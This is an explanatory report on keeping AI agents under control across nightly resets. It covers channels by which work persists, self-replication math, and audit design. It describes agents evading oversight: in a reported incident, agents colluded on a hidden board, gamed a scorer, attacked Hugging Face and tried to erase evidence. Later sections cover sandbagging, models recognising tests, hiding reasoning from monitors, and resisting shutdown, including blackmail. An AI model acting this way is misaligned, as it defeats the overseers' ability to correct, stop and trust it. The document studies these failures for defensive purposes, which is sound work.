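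Suppose the billing agent decides on Tuesday, without asking anyone, to replace the company's tax calculation with its own version. By 2 a.m. it has done half the work. The operator then resets its context, which removes the decision from it. The table lists six things that could still lead the agent to resume the project on Wednesday.

| What Tuesday's run left | Effect on Wednesday's run | What would remove it |
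|---|---|---|
| A handoff note listing the customers still to be moved | The agent treats the list as its own tasks | Correcting or clearing the memory store |
| Changed files, in which half the code uses the new calculation | The agent sees an unfinished change and completes it | Restoring the workspace and undoing any changes already in the shared code |
| A message telling the support team that the new calculation starts on Friday | A colleague asks about progress, and the agent takes this as a request | A correction sent to the support team |
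| A scheduled job that starts the agent at six with a prompt it wrote | The agent begins the day with the project as its assigned task | Cancelling the job |
| An altered setting that makes the test server skip the old tax tests | Every test passes, so the agent sees no reason to stop | Restoring the setting |
| A sub-agent that is still converting customer records | The sub-agent reports its results and asks for the next batch | Stopping the sub-agent |

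A full state reset would remove only the note and the changes in the private workspace. The colleague's question may be the hardest to deal with, because it is an ordinary request from someone entitled to make it. A reviewer would have to trace the question back to the agent's own message to recognise the problem.

If the company had ordered the new tax calculation, it would want most of these things to carry over. The operator therefore can't solve the problem by blocking every channel, and has to find out which work somebody authorised.

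### One coding agent's channels

The six channels that Takashita counted come from an inventory of a commercial coding agent. Takashita, who is at Waseda University's law school and did the work independently of any AI laboratory, asked the agent to list all its tools and classify them by their effects. The agent listed 143 tools and sorted their effects into ten classes. Six classes leave something behind that survives a context reset:

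- changing the code repository,
- changing an outside service,
- publishing something,
- sending a message to a person,
- scheduling a future run,
- starting another agent.

Of the 143 tools, 66 have at least one of these effects. The agent also does its work through these 66 tools, so Takashita considers it hard to make an agent forget without making it useless. For example, a coding agent that can't change a repository is of little use to a software company.

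The inventory also suggests which channels an operator could close with the least disruption. The agent had a shell, a tool that runs any command the agent writes. Takashita worked out which lasting effects the agent could still produce if an operator removed all the specialised tools for each one but kept the shell. The agent could still change the repository, but it could not produce the other five effects, because they required credentials that the shell did not have. The billing company could probably take away publishing and scheduling with little disruption, but it would have to leave the repository open and review the changes.

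Scheduling needs particular attention in a reset cycle because a scheduled job starts the same agent again with a message the agent wrote to itself, while the other channels leave a record or a second agent. If the billing company's reviewer found a serious problem at half past two and refused to restart the agent, the six o'clock job could still start it.

The count covers only one session, and the agent classified the tools from their descriptions. Takashita did not observe a reset, and the inventory leaves out the permission system that can block individual actions. Some of the classifications would also be wrong for the billing agent. The inventory classifies starting a program as leaving nothing behind, but a program on the company's test server could run for weeks. It also classifies files in the agent's closed-off working environment as lasting only for the session, but the billing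 agent's workspace is still there in the morning. The same method would count more than six channels for the billing agent.

### Agents that start other agents

An agent that can start others with the same tools can leave behind a growing population. Takashita models this with two numbers. Each agent makes b attempts to start another agent, and the harness approves each attempt with probability p, independently of the rest. The average number of new agents that each one starts is therefore

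m = b × p.

After n generations, the expected number of agents in the newest generation is mⁿ. If m is below 1, this number shrinks towards zero. At m = 0.9, a single agent leads to ten agents in total on average, including itself. If m is above 1, the population may still die out by chance early on, but it may also grow without limit. If m is exactly 1, the population eventually dies out unless every agent starts exactly one successor and the harness always approves. In that case the chain never ends, and an agent could outlast any number of resets without its population growing.

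In Takashita's simulations with eight attempts per agent, an approval rate of 11.3 percent gives m = 0.9, and no population reached 100,000 agents. An approval rate of 13.8 percent gives m = 1.1, and 21 percent of populations reached that size, even though the harness refused 86 percent of requests. A person who approves only the requests that look reasonable may therefore fail to contain the agents, because containment depends on the approval rate relative to the number of attempts.

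The other way to contain them is to cap the total number of activations. At m = 2, about 90 percent of uncapped populations reached 100,000 agents, while none did under a cap of 4,096. The capped result is true almost by definition, because 4,096 activations can't produce 100,000 agents. The cap guarantees a maximum size, and an operator has to decide how many agents would be tolerable. The activation count also has to carry over from one reset to the next. If the billing company set its counter back to zero each night, the agents would get a new allowance every morning.

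Nightly resets would be too infrequent to contain fast growth. At m = 3, populations that grew without limit took a median of 11 generations to reach 100,000 agents. If each generation took an hour, a population could reach that size between one reset and the next.

Real approvals are unlikely to be independent of one another. A harness might keep a record of its refusals, and a person might become suspicious after the twentieth request. A simpler option is for the company to give sub-agents no tool for starting agents. Growth then ends after one generation at any approval rate, but a sub-agent with a large task can't divide it further.

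### A message board that outlived its agents

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 shared their work on an unsanctioned message board, which resetting any single agent would not have cleared. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, of METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

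The agents were taking a cybersecurity test in which many tasks were impossible, so they looked for a way to trick the program that scored them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Their message board was inside a shared service that OpenAI provided for downloading software packages.

Agents had been leaving each other notes in that service since May. After an outage in early July, OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy on 6 July, erasing every message. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages in the new copy less than a day after the first new run began.

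The habit may have come from the weights. According to OpenAI, the agents that set up the new board had been trained while the old one existed. A later review of the training found that agents had occasionally improvised ways to communicate and that training had reinforced this. But the new agents faced the same impossible tasks and had the same kind of shared service, which might have led them to the same idea without that training. Neither investigation separated these causes.

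About ten hours after the main board appeared, its founder came across a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The new agent decided that it did not need to repeat an inspection the founder had already done, and went on to coordinate hundreds of agents. The file worked like a handoff note, although both agents were running when the founder sent it.

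Several agents also left behind small scripts that would report to the board when the scoring program ran. They couldn't watch the program themselves because the test shut each agent down once it submitted an answer. There were false alarms at first, but a few of the scripts worked. These helped only other agents that were still running.

Technical resets also happened during the incident, when the isolated environments in which the agents ran were sometimes reset in waves. These resets returned an agent's memory to an earlier state and erased recent activity from its transcript, but left its messages on the board. Agents kept automatic logs of the resets to predict them, and some tried to trigger one to delete the record of what they had done. Wijk and colleagues saw no evidence that any agent had succeeded by 13 July, when the period they studied ended. An operator who lets agents influence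 when a reset happens could give them a way to destroy evidence.

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and the investigators could not determine why. All eleven agents that the investigators ranked as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped by then or soon after, and activity fell sharply. Other agents continued until Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. A later group found the board and adopted a method the first group had developed for proving who had written a message. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material that earlier runs had left in the service and used it to regain administrator access.

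Ending the runs was therefore only part of the clean-up. On 20 July, OpenAI disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts they had created and ended six sets of programs they had started. It also began rebuilding the affected systems. By 23 July it had shut down all the work that it knew of involving the model family behind the attack, and had locked away the family's weights. It later found another version from the same family still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

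Wijk and colleagues relied on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they expect that some errors remain. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models ran with reduced safeguards, so the incident is weak evidence of how often agents in ordinary use would behave this way.

### What resetting the agents would have changed

Neither investigation tested a reset cycle, so any answer is an inference from what happened. Nightly resets would have erased each agent's own context, including what the coordinators knew about projects they had followed for days. They would also have cut short the long runs in which agents were most likely to find the board.

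Resetting an agent would not have removed the messages, the shared tools, the stolen credentials or the administrator accounts. A restarted agent with the same impossible task would probably have found the board again, since 53 agents had posted there within three hours of the board's first message. It could have read what the others had learned and anything it had posted before the reset. It would probably also have rejoined the attack. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it, and those that arrived during the attack joined quickly. Resetting one agent at a time might have set the group back a few hours of work per agent and left the project intact.

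Stopping all the agents together and emptying the shared service every night would have done more. The agents first extracted internal data from Hugging Face a little over two days after the main board was founded. A nightly wipe would have interrupted that work twice and forced new agents to repeat much of it. The events of 6 to 8 July suggest that a new board would have appeared each time, but it would have started empty.

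Even wiping OpenAI's systems might not have been enough, because from 9 July the agents also stored data and tools in somebody else's account on an outside platform. A new group would have had to find that account again, but agents had proved good at finding things that others left behind.

### Stopping everything a run started

One way to address these problems is to extend the shutdown to everything the agent has left behind. Lu (2026) calls this coordinated shutdown in *Safe AI Evaluation*. Lu was writing about safety tests, but a company could use the same steps each night.

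The agent's environment records all the work the agent starts or delegates, including scheduled tasks and the permissions they use. The agent can't alter this record. At shutdown, a controller uses the record to find related work, cancel running and waiting tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. It also disables any saved instruction or changed setting that could restart the work. A separate program then checks whether anything is still running or still has access. Before a restart, people check the configuration and any saved state that the next run will use.

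The order of these steps can matter. An agent may have set up a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Stopping the agent would then start the task, so the controller has to disable the task first. If the agent runs a service that must stay available, a trusted replacement has to take over before the agent stops.

Coordinated shutdown would cancel the billing agent's six o'clock job, restore the test setting and end the sub-agent that is converting records. Like a reset, it could not retract the message to the support team. Lu accepts that shutdown can't necessarily undo outside effects.

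The method also makes the agent less useful. The company would have to build reliable record-keeping into every tool that can start something. Where the records are incomplete, the controller can't tell exactly which tasks belong to the agent, so it may stop unrelated work. It would also stop useful work, such as a six-hour test the agent began at midnight. The company could exempt approved jobs, but a reviewer would have to check each exemption, because an exempt job is another way for work to pass from one run to the next.

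### Time limits on sub-agents

Incomplete records are a particular problem with sub-agents, which can keep running after the agent supervising them has stopped. A time limit on every sub-agent would provide a second safeguard, because the harness would end the sub-agent when its time ran out, even if there were no record of which agent started it.

The limit has to fit the reset schedule. If the billing agent starts a sub-agent at half past one with a two-hour limit, the sub-agent will still be working ninety minutes after the nightly stop. Setting every limit to expire by two o'clock would prevent this, but the agent could then delegate only short jobs late in the evening. A fixed limit can also expire in the middle of a job. If that happens during a conversion of customer records, some records will be in the new format and some in the old, and somebody will have to sort them out. A longer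 limit would cause fewer such accidents, but stray sub-agents would run for longer.

A sub-agent could also get around its time limit by starting a replacement shortly before its time runs out. This is the endless chain in Takashita's model, in which each agent starts exactly one successor. To prevent it, the harness would have to give each successor only the time its predecessor had left, so that the whole chain ends when the first agent's time runs out.

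### Reviewed handoff notes

A company could also let work carry over only after someone has read the instructions for it. The billing agent would write one handoff note each night in a fixed form, listing each open task, its state and the support ticket or person it came from. A reviewer would delete any task that nobody had asked for. The unauthorised tax calculation would stand out because it had no ticket, unless the agent had invented one. The reviewer could also catch instructions that an outsider had planted.

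If a company ran twenty agents and each agent's notes took three minutes to check, the review would take an hour every night. Somebody would have to do it overnight, or the agents would stand idle until the office opened. Shorter notes would be quicker to check, but the agents would have to rediscover whatever the notes left out on their next run.

Reviewing the notes would also be of limited use without reviewing the files. If the reviewer deleted the tax project from the list, the agent would still find on Wednesday that half the code used the new calculation, and might reasonably decide to finish the job. The reviewer would also have to restore those files or add a sentence to the notes telling the agent to leave them alone.

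Some harmful notes contain no task. For example, the agent might write that the old tax tests are unreliable and that the next run can ignore their failures. This looks like the practical advice that makes handoff notes worth keeping, and it may be true, but the reviewer would have to run the tests to find out.

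## Whether audits between runs can detect deception

A reviewer can check the agent's note about the tax tests by running the tests. Checking whether the agent deceives the company in general is harder, because a deceptive agent may behave well whenever it expects a check. With a nightly reset cycle, the agent can expect a check at two o'clock.

### What an auditor can examine

An auditor can read the log of the agent's past actions, test how the agent behaves now, or examine the model's internal activity. A known schedule weakens some of these audits more than others.

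Of the evidence an audit can use, a complete log is the least vulnerable to deception. Suppose the billing agent deletes a customer's record. If the harness keeps the log out of the agent's reach, the agent cannot remove the evidence before the audit. But it could still make the deletion look like routine maintenance, so a reviewer may read the log entry and see nothing wrong.

Predictable timing weakens tests of present behaviour most. The auditor gives the agent a task, perhaps a ticket that invites it to skip a security check, and watches what it does. If the agent knows that any ticket arriving just after two is a test, it can pass by behaving well only then. The company can hide the timing by loading Tuesday's saved context into a copy of the agent and setting the copy's clock to three in the afternoon, but the ticket itself may still look artificial.

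Researchers examine a model's internals by measuring the numbers it computes as it reads and writes. They often use a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise a pattern in those numbers, such as one that accompanies lying. An auditor can later run the saved text from an agent's run through the same weights and recover almost the same numbers, so the agent gains little from knowing when audits will happen. But this method requires access to the weights, which a company that rents its model from a developer does not have.

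### How much there is to read, and who can read it

Agents can produce far more text than a person can review. The web note *Claude Opus 4.6 can hypothesize evaluation contexts and locate encrypted answer keys* reports that the model used 40.5 million tokens on a single benchmark problem. That is roughly 30 million words, which would take about 2,000 hours to read. This was an extreme case, and the count may include text that the model processed more than once. But even if the billing agent's log came to only a million tokens a day, reading one day's log would take about 50 hours.

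A program therefore has to do most of the reading and pass suspicious parts to a person, so the audit depends on what the program flags. Wijk and colleagues used AI agents in a similar way to read the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack.

The harness operator can record every action, but may not be able to see the reasoning the model writes before it acts. Even specialist evaluators can't always see it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had three days with Astra and could see its reasoning on two of them. Apollo had no access to the reasoning of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5. A company that rents a model may get only a summary of the reasoning, or none.

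### When an audit deters an agent

Game theorists have studied similar problems since the Cold War. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party obeys rules that it has an incentive to break (von Stengel, 2014). Researchers have applied these games to arms control, tax audits and fare evasion. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) writes that the inspector aims to deter violations and, if that fails, to detect them with the highest possible probability and as soon as possible.

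Suppose an agent gains b from a violation that goes unseen and loses c if the operator catches it. If the operator catches a violation with probability p, the agent's expected gain is

(1 − p) × b − p × c.

The violation doesn't pay if this is zero or less, which means that

p ≥ b / (b + c).

With b = 1 and c = 4, a 20 percent chance of detection is enough to deter the agent. *Timely inspection and deterrence* applies the same reasoning to formal agreements, where inspections deter a party if it expects to gain less by breaking the rules than by keeping them.

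An AI agent pays no fines, so it can lose something only if it cares about what the operator takes away, such as its access to the company's systems or its chance to continue a project tomorrow. Suppose that three of the four units of loss come from future runs and one from losing the rest of today's run. For an agent that cares only about today, c falls to 1 and the threshold rises to 50 percent. If the only audit takes place after the run has ended, this agent has nothing left to lose, so even certain detection would not deter it from a violation that benefits it before then.

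Caring only about today therefore makes an agent harder to deter, even though it removes the motive for long-term plans. These effects partly offset each other, because such an agent gains less from many violations. If the gain b falls to 0.25 while c is 1, the threshold returns to 20 percent. Deterrence remains weaker for violations that benefit the agent within the run, such as faking a test result to close a ticket before midnight.

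Deterrence also requires an agent that weighs the chance of being caught. If training gave the billing agent's model a habit of hiding failed tests, the agent may hide them without considering whether it will be caught. An audit can still catch the agent, and the operator can then refuse to restart it.

### Fixed and random audit times

Suppose the billing agent can switch off a security check for an hour and then switch it back on without the change being logged. If the company inspects the settings at two o'clock every night, it will never catch this as long as the agent keeps the check on at that time. If the company instead inspects at one random moment each day, it has about a 4 percent chance of catching the change on the day it happens.

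To reach the 20 percent threshold, the company could have a program decide at random each hour whether to inspect, with a one in five chance, which averages about five inspections a day. A fixed allowance of five would be worse, because an agent that noticed the inspections could count them and misbehave after the fifth without risk of inspection. Von Stengel's paper builds on a classic game with the same problem, in which an inspector must spread a fixed number of inspections over a larger number of periods.

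Random audit times are a disadvantage when violations must be detected quickly. *Timely inspection and deterrence* adds a "critical time", the period within which inspectors must detect a violation for the agreement to serve its purpose. If the billing company has to discover a leak within three days, a fixed nightly audit of the log always comes in time. If the audits came at completely random moments, averaging one a day, about 5 percent of leaks would occur more than three days before the next audit.

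Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, reach a similar conclusion about a regulator who inspects firms. Periodic reviews are best when the regulator mainly wants information, while random inspections are better when it mainly wants to give firms an incentive to behave well. For the billing company, this favours reading the log every night and testing behaviour at unannounced times. The nightly stop can stay at a fixed time, since the unannounced tests don't have to happen then.

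Announcing the inspection policy may help. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) discusses the advantage an inspector can gain by declaring a strategy and committing to it. The company could tell the agent that it inspects one hour in five without revealing which hours. This works only if the agent believes the company, and knowing about audits may make a deceptive agent more careful.

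### Why repeating an audit adds less than it seems

If an audit catches a certain fault 20 percent of the time, and each audit is independent of the others, the chance that ten audits in a row all miss it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent.

After a full state reset, however, every audit tests the same weights in the same starting state. If the auditor also uses the same test, the agent may pass every time for the same reason. If an audit always catches one in five kinds of fault and never catches the others, its average catch rate is 20 percent, but ten repetitions still miss 80 percent of the kinds of fault. Anthropic's monitoring showed this pattern with simulated attacks.

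Researchers use auditing games to study what audits miss. One team gives a model a hidden fault, and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. In a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective, which involved exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded it. People who know the answer can't play the same game again, so each game produces few results and gives only a rough idea of how reliable an audit is.

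In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so that they could repeat each audit many times. They trained versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and then trained them not to admit it. They used four combinations of training methods for each behaviour, which produced 56 models. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 audits of every model with each set of tools.

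The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of audits using only ordinary conversation. Adding the best tool, which had a second model write varied openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0 percent. The hardest models to audit had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then went through training that explicitly penalised confessions. Audits of these models succeeded 22.2 percent of the time on average, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

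These averages combine faults the investigator found easily with faults it nearly always missed. In ordinary conversation, it found a model's excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 audits, but a tendency to agree with mistaken users in only 17 of 64. When it read transcripts from a standard set of test scenarios instead, it found the concern for animals in 37 audits and the tendency to agree in 41.

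One group of models had a hidden bias against AI regulation. Audits by conversation exposed it in 1 of 16 attempts, and at that rate ten such audits would find it about half the time. Audits with a tool that describes the model's internal activity in words exposed it in 14 of 16 attempts. An operator with time for ten audits would therefore do better to use several methods than to repeat one.

Giving an investigator more tools does not always help. With one tool that altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, the investigator's success rate fell to 22.3 percent, because models often reported faults they did not have and the investigator followed these false leads.

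The results probably overstate what an operator could achieve, because an auditor with ten guesses, one of them right, still has to find out which one, and because the benchmark has no faultless models that an auditor could wrongly flag. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that faults planted by narrow training may be easier to find than faults that develop during normal training. But the investigator, Haiku 4.5, is a small model by current standards, and a stronger one might find more.

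A second AI is a less independent auditor if it resembles the first. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that most of the evaluators in that model's safety assessment came from its own model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. If the billing agent and the program that reads its log use the same model, both may treat the same shortcut as reasonable. The company could have a model from another developer read the log as well.

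### Deliberate underperformance

A company may also audit an agent to find out what it can do, for instance before giving it access to the payment system. Hiding its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, would make the agent look less dangerous than it is.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect models that deliberately underperform. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed unless their input contained a secret trigger, which showed that they still had the ability. The other three were honest, but two of them had odd habits, such as switching languages, that might arouse suspicion. The auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, then another 80 hours in which they could also train the models.

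The table shows how likely the auditors thought it was that each model was underperforming on purpose.

| Model | Truth | After 160 hours without training | After 80 more hours with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Underperformed on many kinds of task | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Underperformed on cybersecurity tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

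In the first phase, the auditors classified only Oak correctly. They were confident that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed, although it was deliberately underperforming. Cedar had learned to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes looked like a real lack of ability. In the second phase, the auditors classified Cedar and Maple correctly but were no longer suspicious enough of Oak.

Probes pointed to deception in one of the underperforming models, but they also falsely flagged honest models that behaved unusually, and the auditors didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

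Training was much better at removing the underperformance than at proving it. After training on a single correct answer to a test question, both underperforming models showed their full ability. Some honest models improved too, so improvement alone did not show that a model had been holding back. Later analysis suggested that the auditors would probably have caught Oak if there had been time to train it on a cybersecurity task.

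An operator who can train the model could therefore measure its abilities more safely by training a copy on a few correct examples, testing the copy and then discarding it. If the operator sets the agent's permissions by the copy's score, it does not need to know whether the original was underperforming. The examples need to come from the same kind of task as the test, because training on other tasks did not reliably work.

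The opposing team made the auditors' task harder by training models specifically to fool them. But the task may still have been easier than auditing a model that underperforms because of its own goals, since Taylor and colleagues caution that training might not restore such a model's performance as readily. One team of auditors and so few models are also too small a sample to estimate a general detection rate. Still, the auditors spent an average of 32 hours per model in the first phase, far longer than a nightly audit allows, and did worse than chance.

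### Agents that recognise a test

A test of present behaviour is misleading if the agent recognises it and acts differently. Suppose the billing agent skips security checks unless it recognises a ticket as a test, and it recognises 80 percent of test tickets. It will then skip the checks on every real ticket but on only one test ticket in five. If the company uses the same test ticket every night and the agent recognises it, repeating the test provides no new information.

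Many models can tell tests from real use when asked. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, then had 12 models judge which was which. The models rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation 76 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Within each commercial family in the study, the newest model did best. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, and more capable models have appeared since.

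A model's ability to recognize tests does not show that it considers, during ordinary work, whether it is being tested, or that it acts on the answer. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 open models in eight experiments and found that the term "evaluation awareness" covers at least three weakly related traits. Only one of 15 correlations between the experimental measures was statistically significant. An auditor who knows that a model is good at spotting tests still has to find out whether it behaves differently when it spots one.

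Developers also count how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that this rate rose from 20 to 80 percent during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In June 2026, Anthropic reported a significantly higher rate for Claude Sonnet 5 than for earlier models.

A model's text gives only a lower limit on what the model recognises. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that researchers examined the model's internal activity during tests and found signs of unstated awareness of being tested in 6.5 percent of turns. The model mentioned this awareness in its text in only 1.1 percent, so an auditor who read only the text would have missed most of the suspected cases. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes could distinguish test prompts from real ones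 to some extent in all six models examined.

OpenAI built its tests of GPT-6 Astra from real work to make them realistic. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given earlier models, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new one. Another model simulated the results of their tool calls. A judge that compared Astra's simulated runs with the originals mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

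Astra still mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6 percent of the runs, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57 percent fewer serious flags. Astra's better conduct therefore did not depend on the awareness it expressed, though unexpressed awareness could have contributed.

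The billing company could build similar tests from last week's tickets. It would need a copy of the workspace from that time and a convincing substitute for each outside system. A mistake in any substitute could reveal the test to the agent.

Astra suspected a test far more often in the six specially designed environments that Apollo Research used. At the highest reasoning setting, it mentioned the possibility in 50.6 percent of samples. At the next setting down, it did so in 41.1 percent, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo nevertheless concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned, because the model suspected a test so often and there was so little time for testing. *Evaluation Awareness in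 Language Models* mentions another case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model for much the same reason.

Awareness of a test can also make an agent behave worse. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked forbidden targets in some simulated cybersecurity tasks, and often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated. The institute could not yet tell whether this influenced the attacks. The result is much less worrying if Astra attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is simulated. But other developers' models have wrongly described real systems as simulated before acting against them. An auditor therefore cannot dismiss bad conduct in a test just because the agent knew it was a test.

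### Reading the model's reasoning

Current models usually write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they act. A billing agent's action log may show that it skipped a test, and its chain of thought may show that it did so to close the ticket faster. An auditor who has both can sometimes tell whether the agent skipped the test by mistake or on purpose.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) acknowledged that detecting deception had become harder with GPT-6 Astra. The model was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it wrote there.

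According to the system card, most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter reasoning, and sometimes almost none. When OpenAI compared longer pieces of reasoning, the gap between the models largely disappeared in most of the test environments it examined closely. Astra can also do more without writing anything down first, which leaves an auditor with only its actions to examine.

To measure how well models control their written reasoning, OpenAI gave them problems and a rule about how to write that reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the rule 60.9 percent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 percent and GPT-5.5 1.7 percent. In one example, Astra wrote about an unrelated scene, as instructed, and still answered correctly. A model that can do this on request might be able to write misleading reasoning for an auditor,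 although the test does not show that it would.

OpenAI also instructed Astra to carry out harmful side tasks, such as disabling monitoring, while it did ordinary coding work in a reconstruction of the company's systems. Astra was substantially better than its predecessor at deceiving a monitor that read only its reasoning, but it almost never deceived one that also saw its actions and was set to flag anything suspicious. OpenAI's regular monitoring system, which has to limit false alarms, sometimes failed to give the sabotage the highest priority, the level at which it pages the security team.

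The operator can use a more sensitive monitor in a nightly audit than during live monitoring, because a false alarm takes up only a reviewer's time once the agent has stopped.

Deliberate underperformance is still hard to catch, even with this advantage. OpenAI notes that many highly destructive actions are obvious from the actions alone, but poor work looks much the same whether or not it is intentional. When instructed to, Astra could underperform without alerting monitors designed to detect it.

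Most of these failures occurred because OpenAI had told the model to evade its monitors. In its other tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a difficult task requires inside unrelated text, so it may be able to conceal only what it can do without written reasoning. In one evaluation, however, Astra shortened its reasoning disproportionately when it was merely told about a monitor, and this sometimes let it evade a monitor that read only its reasoning. A company that announces its audits to deter misconduct may therefore get less informative logs.

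The written record may become less useful in future models. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra's use of looped transformers alarmed several safety experts. In this design, a model passes its internal results through the same layers repeatedly and can do more of its work without writing. The experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI is quite confident that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but it has not established what did.

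The billing company would have to retest its audit whenever it changed models. It could plant 20 known violations in copies of the new agent's logs and count how many the reviewer found. If the reviewer found all 20, the company could be about 95 percent confident that the audit catches at least 86 percent of violations of that kind, but it would learn little about violations that nobody had thought to plant.

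## Whether agents accept being stopped on a schedule

The harness can stop the billing agent at two o'clock whether or not the agent agrees. Whether it agrees still matters, because it has all day before then to interfere. It could edit the script that carries out the stop, set up a job that resumes its work, or persuade an engineer to postpone the stop.

### Why an agent might avoid a stop

The billing agent, like Russell's coffee-fetching robot, has a reason to stay on while it still has bugs to fix, even if it has no fear of death.

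Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds gaps in this argument. An agent may have several goals at once, including respect for what people want, so nobody can predict whether it will resist being stopped without knowing its goals and how it weighs them. An agent that cares about people's interests should also take a request to stop as a sign that continuing may do harm, and it may then prefer to stop.

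This last point is less reassuring about a reset cycle. The two o'clock stop comes every night no matter how well the agent has worked, so it doesn't mean that anything is wrong. The agent would have to accept it for some other reason, such as respect for the company's rules.

However, an agent usually loses less from a reset than from a permanent shutdown. Suppose finishing a task is worth 100 points to the billing agent, and the next run has a 95 percent chance of finishing it from the notes and files. The agent then loses 5 points on average from the reset. If a full state reset wipes the notes and lowers that chance to 50 percent, the average loss rises to 50 points. If the task is the unauthorised tax calculation and the agent expects a reviewer to cancel it, the loss is close to 100 points. An agent with such goals therefore has the strongest reason to resist when a reset would end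 a project that nobody approved.

Some agents may also avoid the restart itself. Conitzer, in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, mentions an experiment with game-playing agents driven by curiosity. They avoided dying even when it only returned them to the start of the game, because the start had become too familiar.

### Preparing for an announced stop

An agent that could be stopped at any moment can take only general precautions, such as saving its work often, but one that knows the time of the stop can plan its last hour. Suppose the billing agent reaches a bug at half past one that normally takes an hour to fix. It could leave the bug for the morning, or start and write down how far it got. It could also skip the tests and send a hurried fix to the shared code at five to two, and the reviewer would then see a closed ticket.

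Advance notice can be useful. In the island study, a five-minute warning let agents update their notes. But notice also gives a disloyal agent time to act. Thorstad describes a 2025 experiment in which Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown, which it would not have had time to do if the shutdown had come without notice.

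The company could stop the agent at a random time between midnight and four. This would make it harder for the agent to plan a last-minute rush, but would also give it less chance to write good notes before the stop. The harness could instead prompt the agent for notes after every ticket.

### Palisade's test and what it measured

The best-known early experiment comes from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. In 2025 its researchers gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Each model used a command to request the next problem. Partway through, the model received a notice that its next use of the command would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model still answered later problems.

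Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. Telling the models to comply with the shutdown lowered the rate to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When the researchers added that the shutdown took priority over any other instruction, Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent.

BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a smaller replication of Palisade's experiment, also found that o4-mini resisted shutdown despite an instruction to allow it, in about 15 percent of 100 runs. Palisade had reported 23.4 percent of 1,000 runs for the same model and condition. With only 100 runs in the replication, the difference could be due to chance.

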